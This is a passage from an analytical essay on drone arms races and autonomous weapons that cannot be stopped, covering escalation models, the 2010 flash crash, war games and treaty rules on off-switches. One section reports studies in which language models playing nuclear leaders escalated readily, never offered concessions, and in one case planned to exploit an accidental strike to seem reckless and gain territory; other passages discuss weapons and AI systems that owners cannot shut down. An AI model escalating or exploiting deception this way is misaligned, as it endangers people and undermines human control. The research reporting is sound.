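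The United States started later, in 2023, when the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of expendable drones. The Pentagon requested $500 million for Replicator for the 2025 financial year, and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) has since absorbed the programme. According to Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*, the group received $225.9 million for 2026, and the Pentagon asked for $53.6 billion for 2027. The request is about 237 times the 2026 amount, but this overstates the increase because the new figure combines drone spending from across the department and the group could take up to five years to spend it.

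Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in October 2026 that the United States would have hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones that year and millions in later years, according to *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026). One existing programme has $1 billion for about 340,000 small drones over two years, according to *Pentagon Drone Production Funding Push Reaches $50B in New Reconciliation* (Primary Ignition, 2026). That is about $2,900 per drone.

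### Cheaper hits and faster redesign

The cost of a hit is the price of a drone divided by its hit rate. A $350 first-person-view drone that hits 15% of the time costs about $2,300 per hit. Adding a $100 guidance module that raises the hit rate to 75% would lower that to $600. But if pilots hit 40% of the time without the module, a hit costs $875 and the module saves only about a third. Sources disagree about whether the hit rate without the module is 15% or 40%.

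TechRadar reports a claim by Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, that Ukrainian drones had hit more than 800,000 verified targets so far in 2026. If Ukraine really makes 10 million drones a year, it would have made about 5 million by the middle of the year, or roughly six for every target hit. This ratio is only a rough guide to the hit rate, because some drones only watch and others fly many missions. Outsiders would also find it hard to verify Fedorov's count.

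Designs are changing quickly too. In the first eight months of 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry approved 1,526 new models of weapons and military equipment, more than six a day, according to UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year*. Russia has been replacing its propeller-driven Shaheds, which fly at up to 185 km/h, with jet-powered ones. It launched 180 jet drones in all of 2025 and 1,400 between early June and mid-August 2026, according to Daily News' *Виробництво реактивних "шахедів" у рф перевищило випуск звичайних "Герань-2"* (2026). Estimates of monthly jet-drone production range from 2,000 to 3,000.

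Fast redesign also makes it harder to keep an off-switch reliable. Engineers should retest the stop command whenever a change to the radio or software might affect it. A manufacturer that needs a new model at the front within weeks may skip those tests.

### Richardson's model of an arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. His arms race model, which Smith (2020) reviews in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, describes how two countries' levels of arms, *x* and *y*, change over time:

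d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The first country builds more when its rival has more arms, and *k* measures how strongly it reacts. The cost of its own arms slows this buildup, and *a* measures how much. The constant *g* stands for grievances that would make it arm even against an unarmed rival. The corresponding constants for the second country are *l*, *b* and *h*.

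If the rivals are identical, start with equal arsenals and have no grievances, both equations reduce to

d*x*/d*t* = (*k* − *a*) × *x*

With *k* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.6 a year, each arsenal grows at a rate of 0.3 a year. An arsenal of 100 becomes about 135 after one year and doubles in ln 2 / 0.3 ≈ 2.3 years.

If *k* is smaller than *a*, the arsenals settle at a stable level, *g* / (*a* − *k*). With *k* = 0.5, *a* = 0.6 and *g* = 10, that level is 100. If *k* rises to 0.55, the level doubles to 200. So a small increase in mutual fear can lead to a much larger build-up even without a runaway race.

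In the model, one country can also end the race by stopping alone, but it ends up with fewer weapons than its rival. Suppose both countries have 100 weapons in the first example, and one freezes its arsenal there. Its rival keeps building, but more slowly, and levels off at 150 weapons, when 0.9 × 100 = 0.6 × *y*. The country that stopped then has an arsenal two-thirds the size of its rival's. Its government might accept this in peacetime, but probably not if it expects an invasion.

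The result depends on the optimistic assumption that a country without grievances reduces its own arsenal if its rival disarms. A real government might attack instead, but the model contains no decision to use force. Richardson said that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

The model also leaves out delays, although a government reacts to what its rival had some time ago. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds a time lag and includes propaganda as well as weapons. Smith notes that an arms race among three countries can be unstable even if each pair would be stable alone. This could matter for the United States, China and Russia.

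Richardson's model fits past races poorly. He found that the military spending of the two European alliances grew exponentially between 1908 and 1914, and took this as support for the model. But Smith points out that spending can also grow exponentially because of domestic pressure from arms makers, or because both sides fear a third country. *Arms Race Modeling* examined twelve pairs of countries commonly described as racing, and found that in most of them each country's spending was independent of the other's. India and Pakistan seemed to fit the model from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down around the time they tested nuclear weapons. The model is useful for seeing how a race could escalate without limit, but not for predicting how many drones a country will own in 2030.

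### Pressure to take people out of the decision

Countries can also compete by giving their weapons more freedom to act. Suppose two fleets of armed drones meet. One fleet needs a person's approval to fire, which takes ten seconds, and the other fires after one second. The slower side will probably lose more drones. It could accept those losses, try to speed up approvals, or remove the approval step. If it removes the step, the two fleets are equally fast, but no person checks either fleet's targets.

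A weapon that no longer needs human approval to attack can still have an off-switch, but people have less time to notice a mistake and stop the attack. If the weapon has to pause for messages from its owner, the off-switch also becomes a greater disadvantage against a faster rival. This increases the right-hand side of the earlier calculation, so an owner who used to keep the switch may now leave it out.

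American officials have openly discussed this pressure. In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, said the United States would not delegate lethal decisions to machines, except for things that happen faster than people can react. But he added that a competitor might be more willing to delegate, and the United States would then have to decide how best to compete. General John Murray, who led the Army's modernisation command, said in 2021 that he was not sure any human could keep up with an attack by a drone swarm.

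These statements show that senior officials expected the pressure, but not that it will overcome their reluctance. Ukraine has stronger reasons than most countries to delegate target selection. It still officially requires a person to select targets, but the reported "Terminator" test suggests that it may not always do so in practice.

Kempkey and colleagues make a broader version of the argument. They study wars that are not between great powers, and suggest that time pressure and scarce resources could lead governments to deploy AI before it is safe. A long war may also weaken a state's institutions, leading officials to give AI systems intelligence, coordination and command work that people used to do. If such a system went wrong in a war zone, outsiders might not see the problem, know its cause or be able to reach the system to shut it down.

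They call this argument the "most speculative" of the three in their paper and do not put a number on the risk. They also give reasons it could be wrong. Commanders may become more cautious in a war, because an unpredictable system can kill their own soldiers or lose a battle. Safer systems may be just as fast and capable, which would give governments little reason to choose less safe ones. Their argument is also about the general ability to control AI, so it does not show that armies will remove off-switches from drones.

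### Fewer soldiers, less influence

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that societies could lose control of AI gradually, without any machine rebelling. Governments listen to people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, governments need people's cooperation less. Competition makes this hard to resist, since a state that keeps people in roles where they are slower or more expensive than AI may fall behind one that replaces them.

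The argument applies to war because soldiers can refuse to fight. In late October 1918, German sailors refused to put to sea for a final battle against the British fleet. Their mutiny grew into a revolution, and Germany signed an armistice on 11 November. Germany was already losing and asking for peace, so the sailors did not end the war by themselves, but they stopped their commanders from extending it. A fleet of drones could not have mutinied for its own reasons. Families of dead soldiers can also press a government to make peace, and a side that fights mainly with machines may have fewer such families.

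This is also one of the best reasons to use drones. Benjamin Jensen, a researcher at CSIS, told Task & Purpose that a drone can hold a frontline position in a soldier's place, which "saves life". An army would be making a terrible trade if it refused to use drones so that its casualties would keep politicians cautious. If drones took soldiers' places, voters, courts and legislatures would have to provide more of the restraint that the risk to soldiers now provides.

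Armies still need people. Russia's drone forces had 80,000 members by January 2026, and Syrskyi expected them to grow to 165,500 that year and almost 210,000 by 2030, according to UNN's *Russia overfulfilled state order for long-range drones, producing over 400 UAVs daily*. People can also lose influence over a war while still serving in it. Millions of conscripts fought for years in the First World War before mutinies became widespread. Kulveit and colleagues identify a plausible way for societies to lose a check on war, but the war in Ukraine is weak evidence for it because both sides still depend on so many soldiers.

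### What could slow the race

Budgets are the most immediate limit. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, the Pentagon's $53.6 billion for drones was part of a $350 billion request that Congress would have to approve through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Oliverio, however, treats the $50 billion that Hegseth mentioned in October as separate money. In November the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said the $350 billion package was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). The Senate's bill offers DAWG an additional $3 billion, about 6% of the $53.6 billion. UA.News' *US Senate subcommittee proposes $1.1 trillion for defense in 2027* notes that the bill still has to pass both chambers.

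This limit is political and could change. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts the defence budget at 3.22% of national output, well below the Cold War average. A frightened Congress could pay for many more drones. Battle losses also keep fleets from growing, as the earlier calculations showed, but they give governments a reason to order replacements. Ukrainian intelligence describes Russia's large order as a bet on exhausting Ukraine's air defences. If that is right, Russia expects to lose most of the drones.

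Some past arms races ended by agreement. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty limiting their battleships. The world's nuclear arsenals have fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, partly because of treaties and partly because the Soviet Union could no longer afford to compete. But the end of a race does not guarantee peace. Germany had largely given up on matching the British navy by 1912, because its army needed the money, and the two countries were at war two years later. Drones are also harder to count than battleships, because small workshops can make them and a software update can make a drone autonomous without changing how it looks.

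Paul Scharre, a researcher on military technology, argued in 2021 that "arms race" was the wrong term for competition in AI, because military spending on AI was not growing fast enough to count as one. Kempkey and colleagues take this objection seriously and add that countries may simply be modernising in parallel. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request weakens Scharre's point about spending, at least for drones, but Congress has not approved it.

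Cheap defences could also cancel much of the advantage of making more drones. Defenders now often shoot drones down with expensive missiles. A Shahed drone costs an estimated $20,000 to $70,000, while a Patriot interceptor costs roughly $4 million, enough to buy between 57 and 200 Shaheds. Fox News' *Pentagon jumps from $225M to $55B on drones* reports that American officials call this difference in cost a "math problem". Ukraine is therefore turning to small interceptor drones. If one costs $3,000 and hits half the time, shooting down a Shahed costs $6,000 on average, which is less than the Shahed itself costs. The Pentagon's drone request also includes $14.4 billion for defences against drones.

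But attackers respond to better defences. In June 2026 Syrskyi said Russia planned to raise the share of jet drones in its strikes to 50% (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Russia to Double Jet Drone Strikes to 50%*). A propeller-driven Shahed at full speed takes about 195 seconds to cover ten kilometres, while a jet drone flying at 500 km/h takes 72. Interceptors may keep up, but their operators will have less time to identify each target. A successful defence could therefore slow the race to build more weapons but strengthen the case for letting machines decide when to fire.

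## How weapons that cannot be stopped could start, widen or prolong a war

In an arms race, automated weapons have more chances to encounter each other, and people have less time to check what the weapons do. A weapon that nobody can stop could start a war by attacking in response to an error or an ambiguous act. It could widen a war by responding to enemy machines faster than leaders can confer, or prolong one by continuing to fight after its owner has agreed to a ceasefire.

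*Escalation* is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Governments often escalate deliberately. Horowitz and colleagues call escalation *accidental* if nobody chose the act, as when a faulty drone fires on a ship. They call it *inadvertent* if someone chose the act without realizing that the other side would see it as escalation. For example, an admiral might send armed drones to patrol 20 km from a rival's coast, unaware that the rival treats anything within 30 km as an attack. Better engineering can prevent the faulty shot but not the admiral's mistake, because his drones work as intended.

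### An automatic reply to a mistake

Several things have to go wrong before an error can start a war. A weapon attacks something it should not, or a sensor falsely reports an attack. The side that appears to be under attack believes the attack is real and deliberate, and its weapons fire back before anyone has checked. Leaders on both sides then keep fighting instead of apologising.

So far, people have stopped this sequence in time. Horowitz and colleagues know of no war that began by accident, although accidents have often raised tensions. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a cruise missile that flew about 124 km into Pakistan and crashed without killing anyone. India took two days to admit the mistake. Pakistan, which like India has nuclear weapons, protested but did not fire back. The missile was over Pakistan for less than four minutes, so a system programmed to fire back at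 any missile from India could have done so before Pakistan's leaders knew what had happened.

In IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?*, the physicist Mark Gubrud says the *Vincennes* shootdown of 1988 followed a classic pattern for accidental war, in which people relied on complex automated systems under time pressure and uncertain warnings. He fears that networks of autonomous weapons could start a war by accident, partly because hostile teams design them in secret. Paul Scharre has suggested agreeing on "rules of the road" and keeping people in the networks as fail-safes. Gubrud doubts that people would stay calm while machines reported an attack, and thinks the weapons might already be fighting before anyone identified a false alarm.

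The *Vincennes* shootdown did not lead to a full war between Iran and the United States. Leaders can therefore avoid a full war even after a terrible mistake, but only if they get to decide how to respond. Automatic retaliation takes that decision away from them, and no past case shows what would happen next.

The risk of war also rises with the number of encounters. Suppose rival drones meet 1,000 times a year, one meeting in 10,000 produces a mistaken attack, and one mistaken attack in 20 leads to war. On average, there would be a mistaken attack every ten years and a war every 200 years. With 50,000 meetings a year, there would be a war every four years on average, even if each drone were just as reliable. These figures are invented, but they show why a small fleet's good safety record is weak evidence that a large fleet would be safe.

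A third party could also deliberately cause the first attack by hacking one country's weapon and using it against another country. Horowitz and colleagues call this *catalytic escalation*. Removing the weapon's radio link would not fully prevent such hacking, because malicious software could still enter through maintenance equipment.

### The flash crash of 2010

In a *flash war*, automated systems escalate a fight faster than people can intervene. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* mentions flash wars among the new risks people expect from military AI. The name comes from the American stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell roughly 1,000 points during the day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading*.

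Two American regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, investigated the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). They traced it to a mutual fund company that wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The price of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so selling the contracts protected the company against a fall in the shares it owned. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote the regulators' account of what happened:

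1. At 2:32 p.m. the company started a selling algorithm. It aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts that all traders had exchanged in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

2. Fast trading programs bought many of the contracts and then sold them on, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, and the company's algorithm sold more in response.

3. By 2:45 p.m. the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the price had fallen rapidly.

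4. At 2:45:28 p.m. buyers were offering to take fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's computers automatically stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trade could go through.

5. Trading resumed at 2:45:33 p.m. The price steadied and soon began to recover.

There were too few buyers. Mother Jones (2010) quotes the regulators' finding that long-term sellers sold over 80,000 contracts as prices fell, while long-term buyers took only about 50,000. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the short-term traders together never held more than 6,000 contracts net. They also found that the fast traders' usual pattern of buying and selling did not change during the crash, so it did not require their programs to malfunction.

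Under the 9% rule, the algorithm's own sales could lead it to sell more. If each contract it sold changed hands five times, those trades would lead it to sell another 0.45 contracts, and the effect would fade. If each changed hands 15 times, it would sell another 1.35, and its sales would keep growing. The threshold is about 11 trades per contract, because 9% of 11 is roughly one.

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited its pause with giving traders time to place the orders that led to the recovery. The company had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the timing supports its claim. But the pause applied only to the E-mini, and some individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Regulators soon approved a rule requiring all American exchanges to stop trading a share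 for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney (2010).

Every E-mini trade went through the exchange's computers, so the exchange could stop all traders at once without their consent. Nobody can stop both sides in a war that way, and a side that stops alone may lose its ships. Exchanges also cancelled many of the worst trades afterwards, but nobody can undo a missile strike. A falling price eventually attracts buyers, who push it back up, whereas losing a ship may give a navy more reason to fire.

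In *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, Sauer (2016) cites trading algorithms as a warning and argues that nobody could test or truly foresee how two enemies' autonomous systems would interact. A navy usually cannot get its rival's software to use in an exercise, whereas a bank can at least study past trading.

### When each attack provokes a larger one

Suppose two groups of automated weapons exchange fire every ten seconds, and each reply is 1.2 times as large as the attack before it. There are 30 replies in five minutes, so the intensity rises by a factor of

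1.2^30 ≈ 237

If each reply is only 0.8 times as large, the factor is 0.8^30 ≈ 0.001, and the fighting dies out.

In the simplest case, the ratio is the share of attacks that the weapons detect, multiplied by the average number of shots they fire in response to each one. Weapons that detect 80% of attacks and fire back 1.5 shots on average have a ratio of 1.2. If they fire back one shot, the ratio is 0.8. A small change to the firing rules can therefore turn a brief clash into one that keeps growing. Better sensors also raise the ratio, because the weapons respond to attacks they would otherwise have missed. Battle damage lowers it, because a destroyed launcher cannot fire back. A gun that only shoots down incoming missiles may lower it too, as long as the other side's weapons do not treat its fire as an attack.

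If the sides reply at different ratios, the fighting grows only if the two ratios multiplied together exceed 1. Suppose one side returns 1.5 times the fire it receives and the other returns 0.6 times. The product is 0.9, so the fighting fades. One side can therefore prevent a runaway exchange without an agreement, though it has to accept more fire than it returns. If the more aggressive side raises its ratio to 1.8, the product is 1.08 and the fighting grows.

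Ammunition limits the exchange, but only after the two sides have fired almost everything they have. Suppose they fire one missile in the first ten seconds, and 1.2 times as many in each ten seconds as in the ten before. If they have 1,000 missiles between them, they run out in about five minutes. If they have 50, they run out in a little over two minutes. The limit is therefore not much of a safeguard for a large fleet.

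Travel time can slow the exchange down much more. A missile flying at one kilometre a second takes five minutes to cover 300 km. If each side waits for a missile to land before replying, 30 replies take two and a half hours, and leaders have time to telephone each other. But if the weapons fire when they detect a launch, each reply can follow within seconds, and hundreds of missiles may be in the air before the first one lands. Waiting for impact would be safer for both sides, but a commander who expects to lose the launchers in the attack may refuse to wait.

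Tanks are too slow for the war Sharkey imagines, in which they come close to Helsinki 22 minutes after the first mistake. At 60 km an hour, a tank would cover only 22 km in that time, and Helsinki is more than 150 km from the Russian border. Aircraft could get there in time, but a flash war is most plausible at short range, for example between ships and drones already close enough to attack each other.

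A clash of this kind could end within minutes and still lead to a much larger war. Horowitz and colleagues warn that a government might escalate to nuclear weapons if it fears losing a conventional war before it understands what is happening. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that AI's effect on stability depends fundamentally on whether countries can retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government that is sure it could retaliate has less reason to panic if it loses a fleet.

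Automation could also help leaders avoid escalation. Horowitz and colleagues point out that software can process more sensor data than people can, which could reassure a government that no surprise attack is under way. A navy could benefit from software that tracks a rival's ships but still be endangered by software that fires on them.

### What war games have found

Nobody has fought a flash war, so researchers have tried to study one through games. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a game set in a future where China dominates its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it. All four countries had AI and autonomous systems.

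Players gave their systems different levels of autonomy to signal resolve, much as Schelling's driver throws away the steering wheel. The systems' speed then led to inadvertent escalation. Yuna Wong, who led the study, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the machines escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage. The researchers concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding an opponent's signals, especially signals of de-escalation. For example, software might treat a ship's slow turn away as only a change of course, when a captain might recognise it as a gesture of peace.

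RAND calls the study exploratory, and a single game cannot show how likely such escalation is. People can also misjudge each other without machines. A US Department of Defense (2014) report describes a simulated war in which China deliberately avoided American forces but attacked another target, which was enough to bring the United States into the war. The Americans then crossed China's red line by striking the Chinese mainland. In another series of games, reported in CSIS's *The Coming Storm*, most participants felt a natural pull to escalate even though they expected to gain little from it. The RAND result is therefore better evidence that machine speed can make an existing problem harder to manage than that machines create it.

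### Language models as heads of state

Other researchers have replaced the human players with large language models, the kind of AI that generates text. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run eight fictional countries. All five models they tested showed some tendency to escalate, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The same year Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and were easily influenced by how the researchers described the scenario.

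Those models are now old. Payne, a researcher at King's College London, tested newer ones in a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both leaders announced an intention and privately chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announced intention. Occasionally the program replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the player that had made the choice knew it was an accident.

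In 95% of the games, both sides made nuclear threats or gestures. Claude used battlefield nuclear weapons or went further in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. When one side took an action at the nuclear level, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing, although models sometimes reduced their level of violence.

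The accidents in Payne's games are the most relevant part for weapons that fire by mistake. They occurred in 86% of the games, and the opponent could not tell them from deliberate attacks. Some models tried to exploit them. In one game, Gemini wrote that its accident had probably made it look reckless and that it would use this to secure the territory it had gained. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once, while GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident enlarged a nuclear action it had already chosen.

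These percentages come from a small number of games. Each model played a side only 14 times, so GPT-5.2's two all-out wars make up 14% of its record. The rules may also have encouraged aggression. In 12 of the games, the models faced a deadline, after which a losing position became final. GPT-5.2 used battlefield nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline but in only 17% of those without one. The scenarios differed in other ways too, so Payne cannot fully isolate the deadline's effect.

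The experiment does provide evidence about AI advisers. If a general asks a language model for options in a crisis, the model may suggest threats and leave out concessions, and its advice may change sharply when the general mentions a deadline. A model that is cautious in one test may therefore not be cautious in another. The same concern would apply to an AI agent commanding a fleet.

But the games are very weak evidence of how a drone swarm would behave. A typical drone's software does not calculate whether a concession would make its country look weak. The danger from a swarm depends on how quickly it returns fire, how often it mistakes something for an attack and how many shots it fires. Payne's models took turns of no particular length, so his results cannot provide any of these figures. To estimate them, researchers would need to run both sides' control software against each other with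 realistic sensor errors.

### Can leaders shrug off the loss of a drone?

Uncrewed weapons may well make escalation less likely, because nobody dies when an enemy destroys one. On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth more than $100 million. President Trump prepared to strike Iranian targets, then called off the attack. He said he had learned that about 150 people might die, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. An Iranian commander said his forces could also have shot down a crewed American aircraft nearby but had chosen not to.

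In March 2023 a Russian fighter hit the propeller of an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and the drone's operators had to bring it down in the water. The United States protested and continued its flights, but did not retaliate with force.

The United States responded more forcefully when Americans died. In the months before January 2024, Iran-backed militias attacked American forces in the Middle East more than 150 times, and the United States replied with limited strikes. On 28 January a drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan. Five days later the United States hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria.

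The fighting in the RAND game followed a similar pattern and escalated until people died, although the game's designers had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. Wong said that the first deaths "really raised the temperature". RAND also found that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. A government shows that it is serious by putting soldiers in danger, whereas an enemy may think it can destroy a few drones without consequences. If so, drones may lead to more incidents, even though each one is less dangerous.

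The shootdowns are evidence for restraint, but in both cases people decided how to respond, and they had hours or days to do it. Trump could call off his attack because no machine had already retaliated. Losing the same drone would be much more dangerous if nearby weapons were programmed to destroy whatever had fired at it, particularly if the launcher had a crew.

### Ending a war with weapons that fight on

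A ceasefire requires both sides' forces to stand down. A government that cannot stop its weapons can promise to launch no more of them, but it cannot credibly promise that the attacks will end at once.

Weapons that cannot be shut off need not prevent a ceasefire. If a war kills 500 people a day and leftover weapons would kill 50 in total, both governments still have a strong reason to sign. They can also allow time for the weapons to expire. If neither side launches anything after midnight and no weapon can fly for more than nine hours, a ceasefire can begin at nine in the morning. Armies have long needed such delays. In 1918, delegates signed the armistice for the western front soon after five in the morning, but it took effect at eleven so that the order could reach the troops.

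The delay is harder to accept when a weapon can run for longer. Russia's Poseidon is a nuclear-armed torpedo powered by its own reactor. Horowitz and colleagues calculate that at its reported top speed of 70 knots it would take about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland, and about 57 hours from the Barents Sea. Even from near Bermuda it would take more than ten hours. If nobody can recall it, Russian leaders could be negotiating an end to a war while a nuclear attack was still on its way. There is no evidence that Poseidon chooses its own targets, so it does not count as an autonomous weapon, but an autonomous weapon with the same endurance would pose the same problem.

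Leftover weapons also make cheating harder to detect. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its enemy is secretly breaking a ceasefire, and a cheating enemy would attack on 90% of days. If an honest enemy has good control of its weapons, a stray attack happens on only 5% of days. The chance that an enemy is cheating, given that an attack has happened, is then

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 82%

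If an honest enemy has many weapons it cannot stop, and stray attacks happen on 60% of days, the chance that an enemy who attacks is cheating is only about 27%. A single attack is then less likely to end the ceasefire, because it may have an innocent explanation. But a cheat can use the same explanation, so each side has less reason to trust the ceasefire from the start.

Accusations of broken truces are already common when people control the weapons. After Russia declared a 30-hour truce in Ukraine at Easter 2025, Zelensky accused it of nearly 3,000 violations, and Russia accused Ukraine of many too. Weapons that neither side could recall would give both governments another excuse for violations and make it harder for monitors to establish what happened.

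Hiroo Onoda's case shows that fighters who cannot be recalled do not necessarily keep a war going. Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant, kept fighting on the Philippine island of Lubang until 1974, almost 29 years after Japan's surrender. He dismissed leaflets and messages about the surrender as enemy tricks, and stopped only when his former commander travelled to the island and relieved him of duty. He and his companions killed about 30 people, but the Philippines and Japan remained at peace because both governments knew that Japan had not ordered the attacks. A drone that rejected a genuine stop order as a forgery could be just as deadly without restarting a war, if the other side accepted that the drone's owner had tried to stop it.

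The owner could make this easier to believe by telling the enemy where the remaining weapons are, what they attack and when their power will run out. The enemy could then keep people away or destroy the weapons. Armies already hand over maps of minefields after some wars. Details of a drone's sensors and targeting rules are more sensitive, because the enemy could use them to defeat the whole fleet if the ceasefire collapsed. A government could much more easily reveal a time by which every weapon will have shut itself down, but only if the designers built in such a limit.

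## Rules that would require a working off-switch

No treaty yet requires an autonomous weapon to have an off-switch or a time limit, but one does require a time limit for some land mines. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted that treaty, Amended Protocol II, in 1996. Its strictest technical rules apply to mines scattered from aircraft, rockets or artillery. Nobody can map such mines exactly, so the protocol requires them to make themselves harmless after a set time.

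### Mines that have to expire

The Protocol requires that no more than 10% of scattered antipersonnel mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and that no more than 0.1% still work as mines after 120 days.

The second limit depends on a back-up to the self-destruct mechanism. The Protocol calls this back-up "self-deactivation", meaning only that a mine becomes inert because a part it needs, such as a battery, has run out. If the self-destruct mechanism fails in 10% of mines, the back-up has to disable 99% of those to reduce the share of mines that still work to one in 1,000.

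The rules for scattered anti-vehicle mines are much looser. These mines must have a way to destroy or neutralise themselves, and a back-up that stops them from working once they no longer serve their military purpose, but only "to the extent feasible". The rules set no percentage or number of days.

The 1991 Gulf War, fought before the Protocol existed, gives some idea of how well self-destruct mechanisms work. American forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines, most of them anti-vehicle. The Pentagon claimed a failure rate of one in 10,000, which would have left about 12. But in 2002 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported that a contractor clearing one of seven sectors in Kuwait had found well over a thousand. That is still only about 1% of the total, so the mechanism prevented most of the long-term danger. The batteries in the remaining mines had probably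 run down, but a clearance worker cannot safely assume that.

The Protocol also let governments delay compliance with the antipersonnel standards for up to nine years, and China and Pakistan did so. Many other governments thought the rules were too weak, and in 1997 they agreed on a separate treaty that bans all antipersonnel mines, including those that destroy themselves. Amended Protocol II still binds the five countries that have recently left the 1997 treaty, but they may lay long-lasting mines by hand inside marked, fenced and guarded areas, where the 30-day and 120-day limits do not apply.

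### China's definition of an unacceptable weapon

In a 2018 position paper for the CCW, China listed five characteristics of the weapons it wanted states to discuss. Such a weapon is lethal, acts without human control throughout its task, and kills indiscriminately. Nobody can stop it once it starts, which the paper called "impossibility for termination". It also learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected, which the paper called "evolution". A 2022 working paper used the same five characteristics to describe "unacceptable" weapons that states should prohibit.

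China's list comes close to describing weapons that nobody can switch off, but critics object that it may prohibit nothing that anyone builds. If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable, the ban does not cover the original Harpy drone, because it attacks only radars and does not learn. The ban probably would not cover Russia's V2U drone either, even if nobody can recall it. International law already forbids indiscriminate weapons, so banning only those that also have four other faults adds very little. A manufacturer could also avoid the ban by adding an unreliable off-switch, because a weapon whose stop command works one time in ten is not impossible to stop.

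A ban on weapons that nobody has can be useful because no army depends on them yet. CCW members banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before anyone had used them in a war. China's 2022 paper also described "acceptable" weapons, which people can suspend at any time. A Ukrainian drone with a TFL-1 module would fail this demanding standard whenever jamming cut the radio link. But many existing weapons, including the Harpy, fit neither description, and the paper leaves their status unclear.

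### The draft of December 2025

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts worked for three years on possible elements of an agreement. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is the version of 18 December 2025. LAWS is the diplomats' abbreviation for lethal autonomous weapon systems. The draft would prohibit the use of such a weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. It also lists measures that states "should" take to ensure human judgement and control:

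- They should make sure that a weapon "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself.
- They should restrict what it attacks, for how long, over what area, and how many attacks it makes on its own.
- They should prevent it from significantly changing the parameters of its mission without human intervention, including through machine learning during use.

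Because the clause says "and/or", a government can choose between a remote stop command and a built-in limit. A remote command can fail under jamming, while a timer cannot stop the weapon early if a ceasefire is declared. The original Harpy could satisfy the clause because it destroys itself when its fuel runs low, even though nobody can recall it.

The draft does not define "timely", so engineers cannot test a weapon against it. A minute may be soon enough for a drone circling over empty fields, but the gun that killed nine soldiers at Lohatlha could fire about 18 shells a second. Negotiators could set numerical limits, as the mine rules do. They might require 99% of weapons to stop attacking within 60 seconds of an order, and allow no more than one in 1,000 to attack after six hours even if jamming blocks every order. These figures are only examples, but engineers could test a weapon against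 them.

A limit on the number of attacks can protect people without any radio link. If a gun has to stop after three attacks and wait for new permission, jamming cannot make it carry out a fourth. The limit offers much less protection against drones that explode on their targets, because each drone attacks only once. A swarm of 1,000 could make 1,000 attacks without breaking the limit, unless the limit applied to the whole swarm.

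The clause on mission parameters partly addresses the worry about software that resists being stopped. It would cover a weapon that extended its own time limit or added a type of target to its list. It might not cover the imagined patrol boat that changes course to get out of radio range, since the owner may count its route as ordinary navigation.

### What was wrong with "timely"?

Delegates argued about these measures in Geneva during the group's last week of talks, which began on 31 August 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one session, includes an American proposal to delete "in a timely manner". The American delegate said that the laws of war set no general limit on how long a weapon may operate. He proposed measures "to the extent feasible" to neutralise or deactivate a weapon once it no longer serves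 the military purpose it was activated for.

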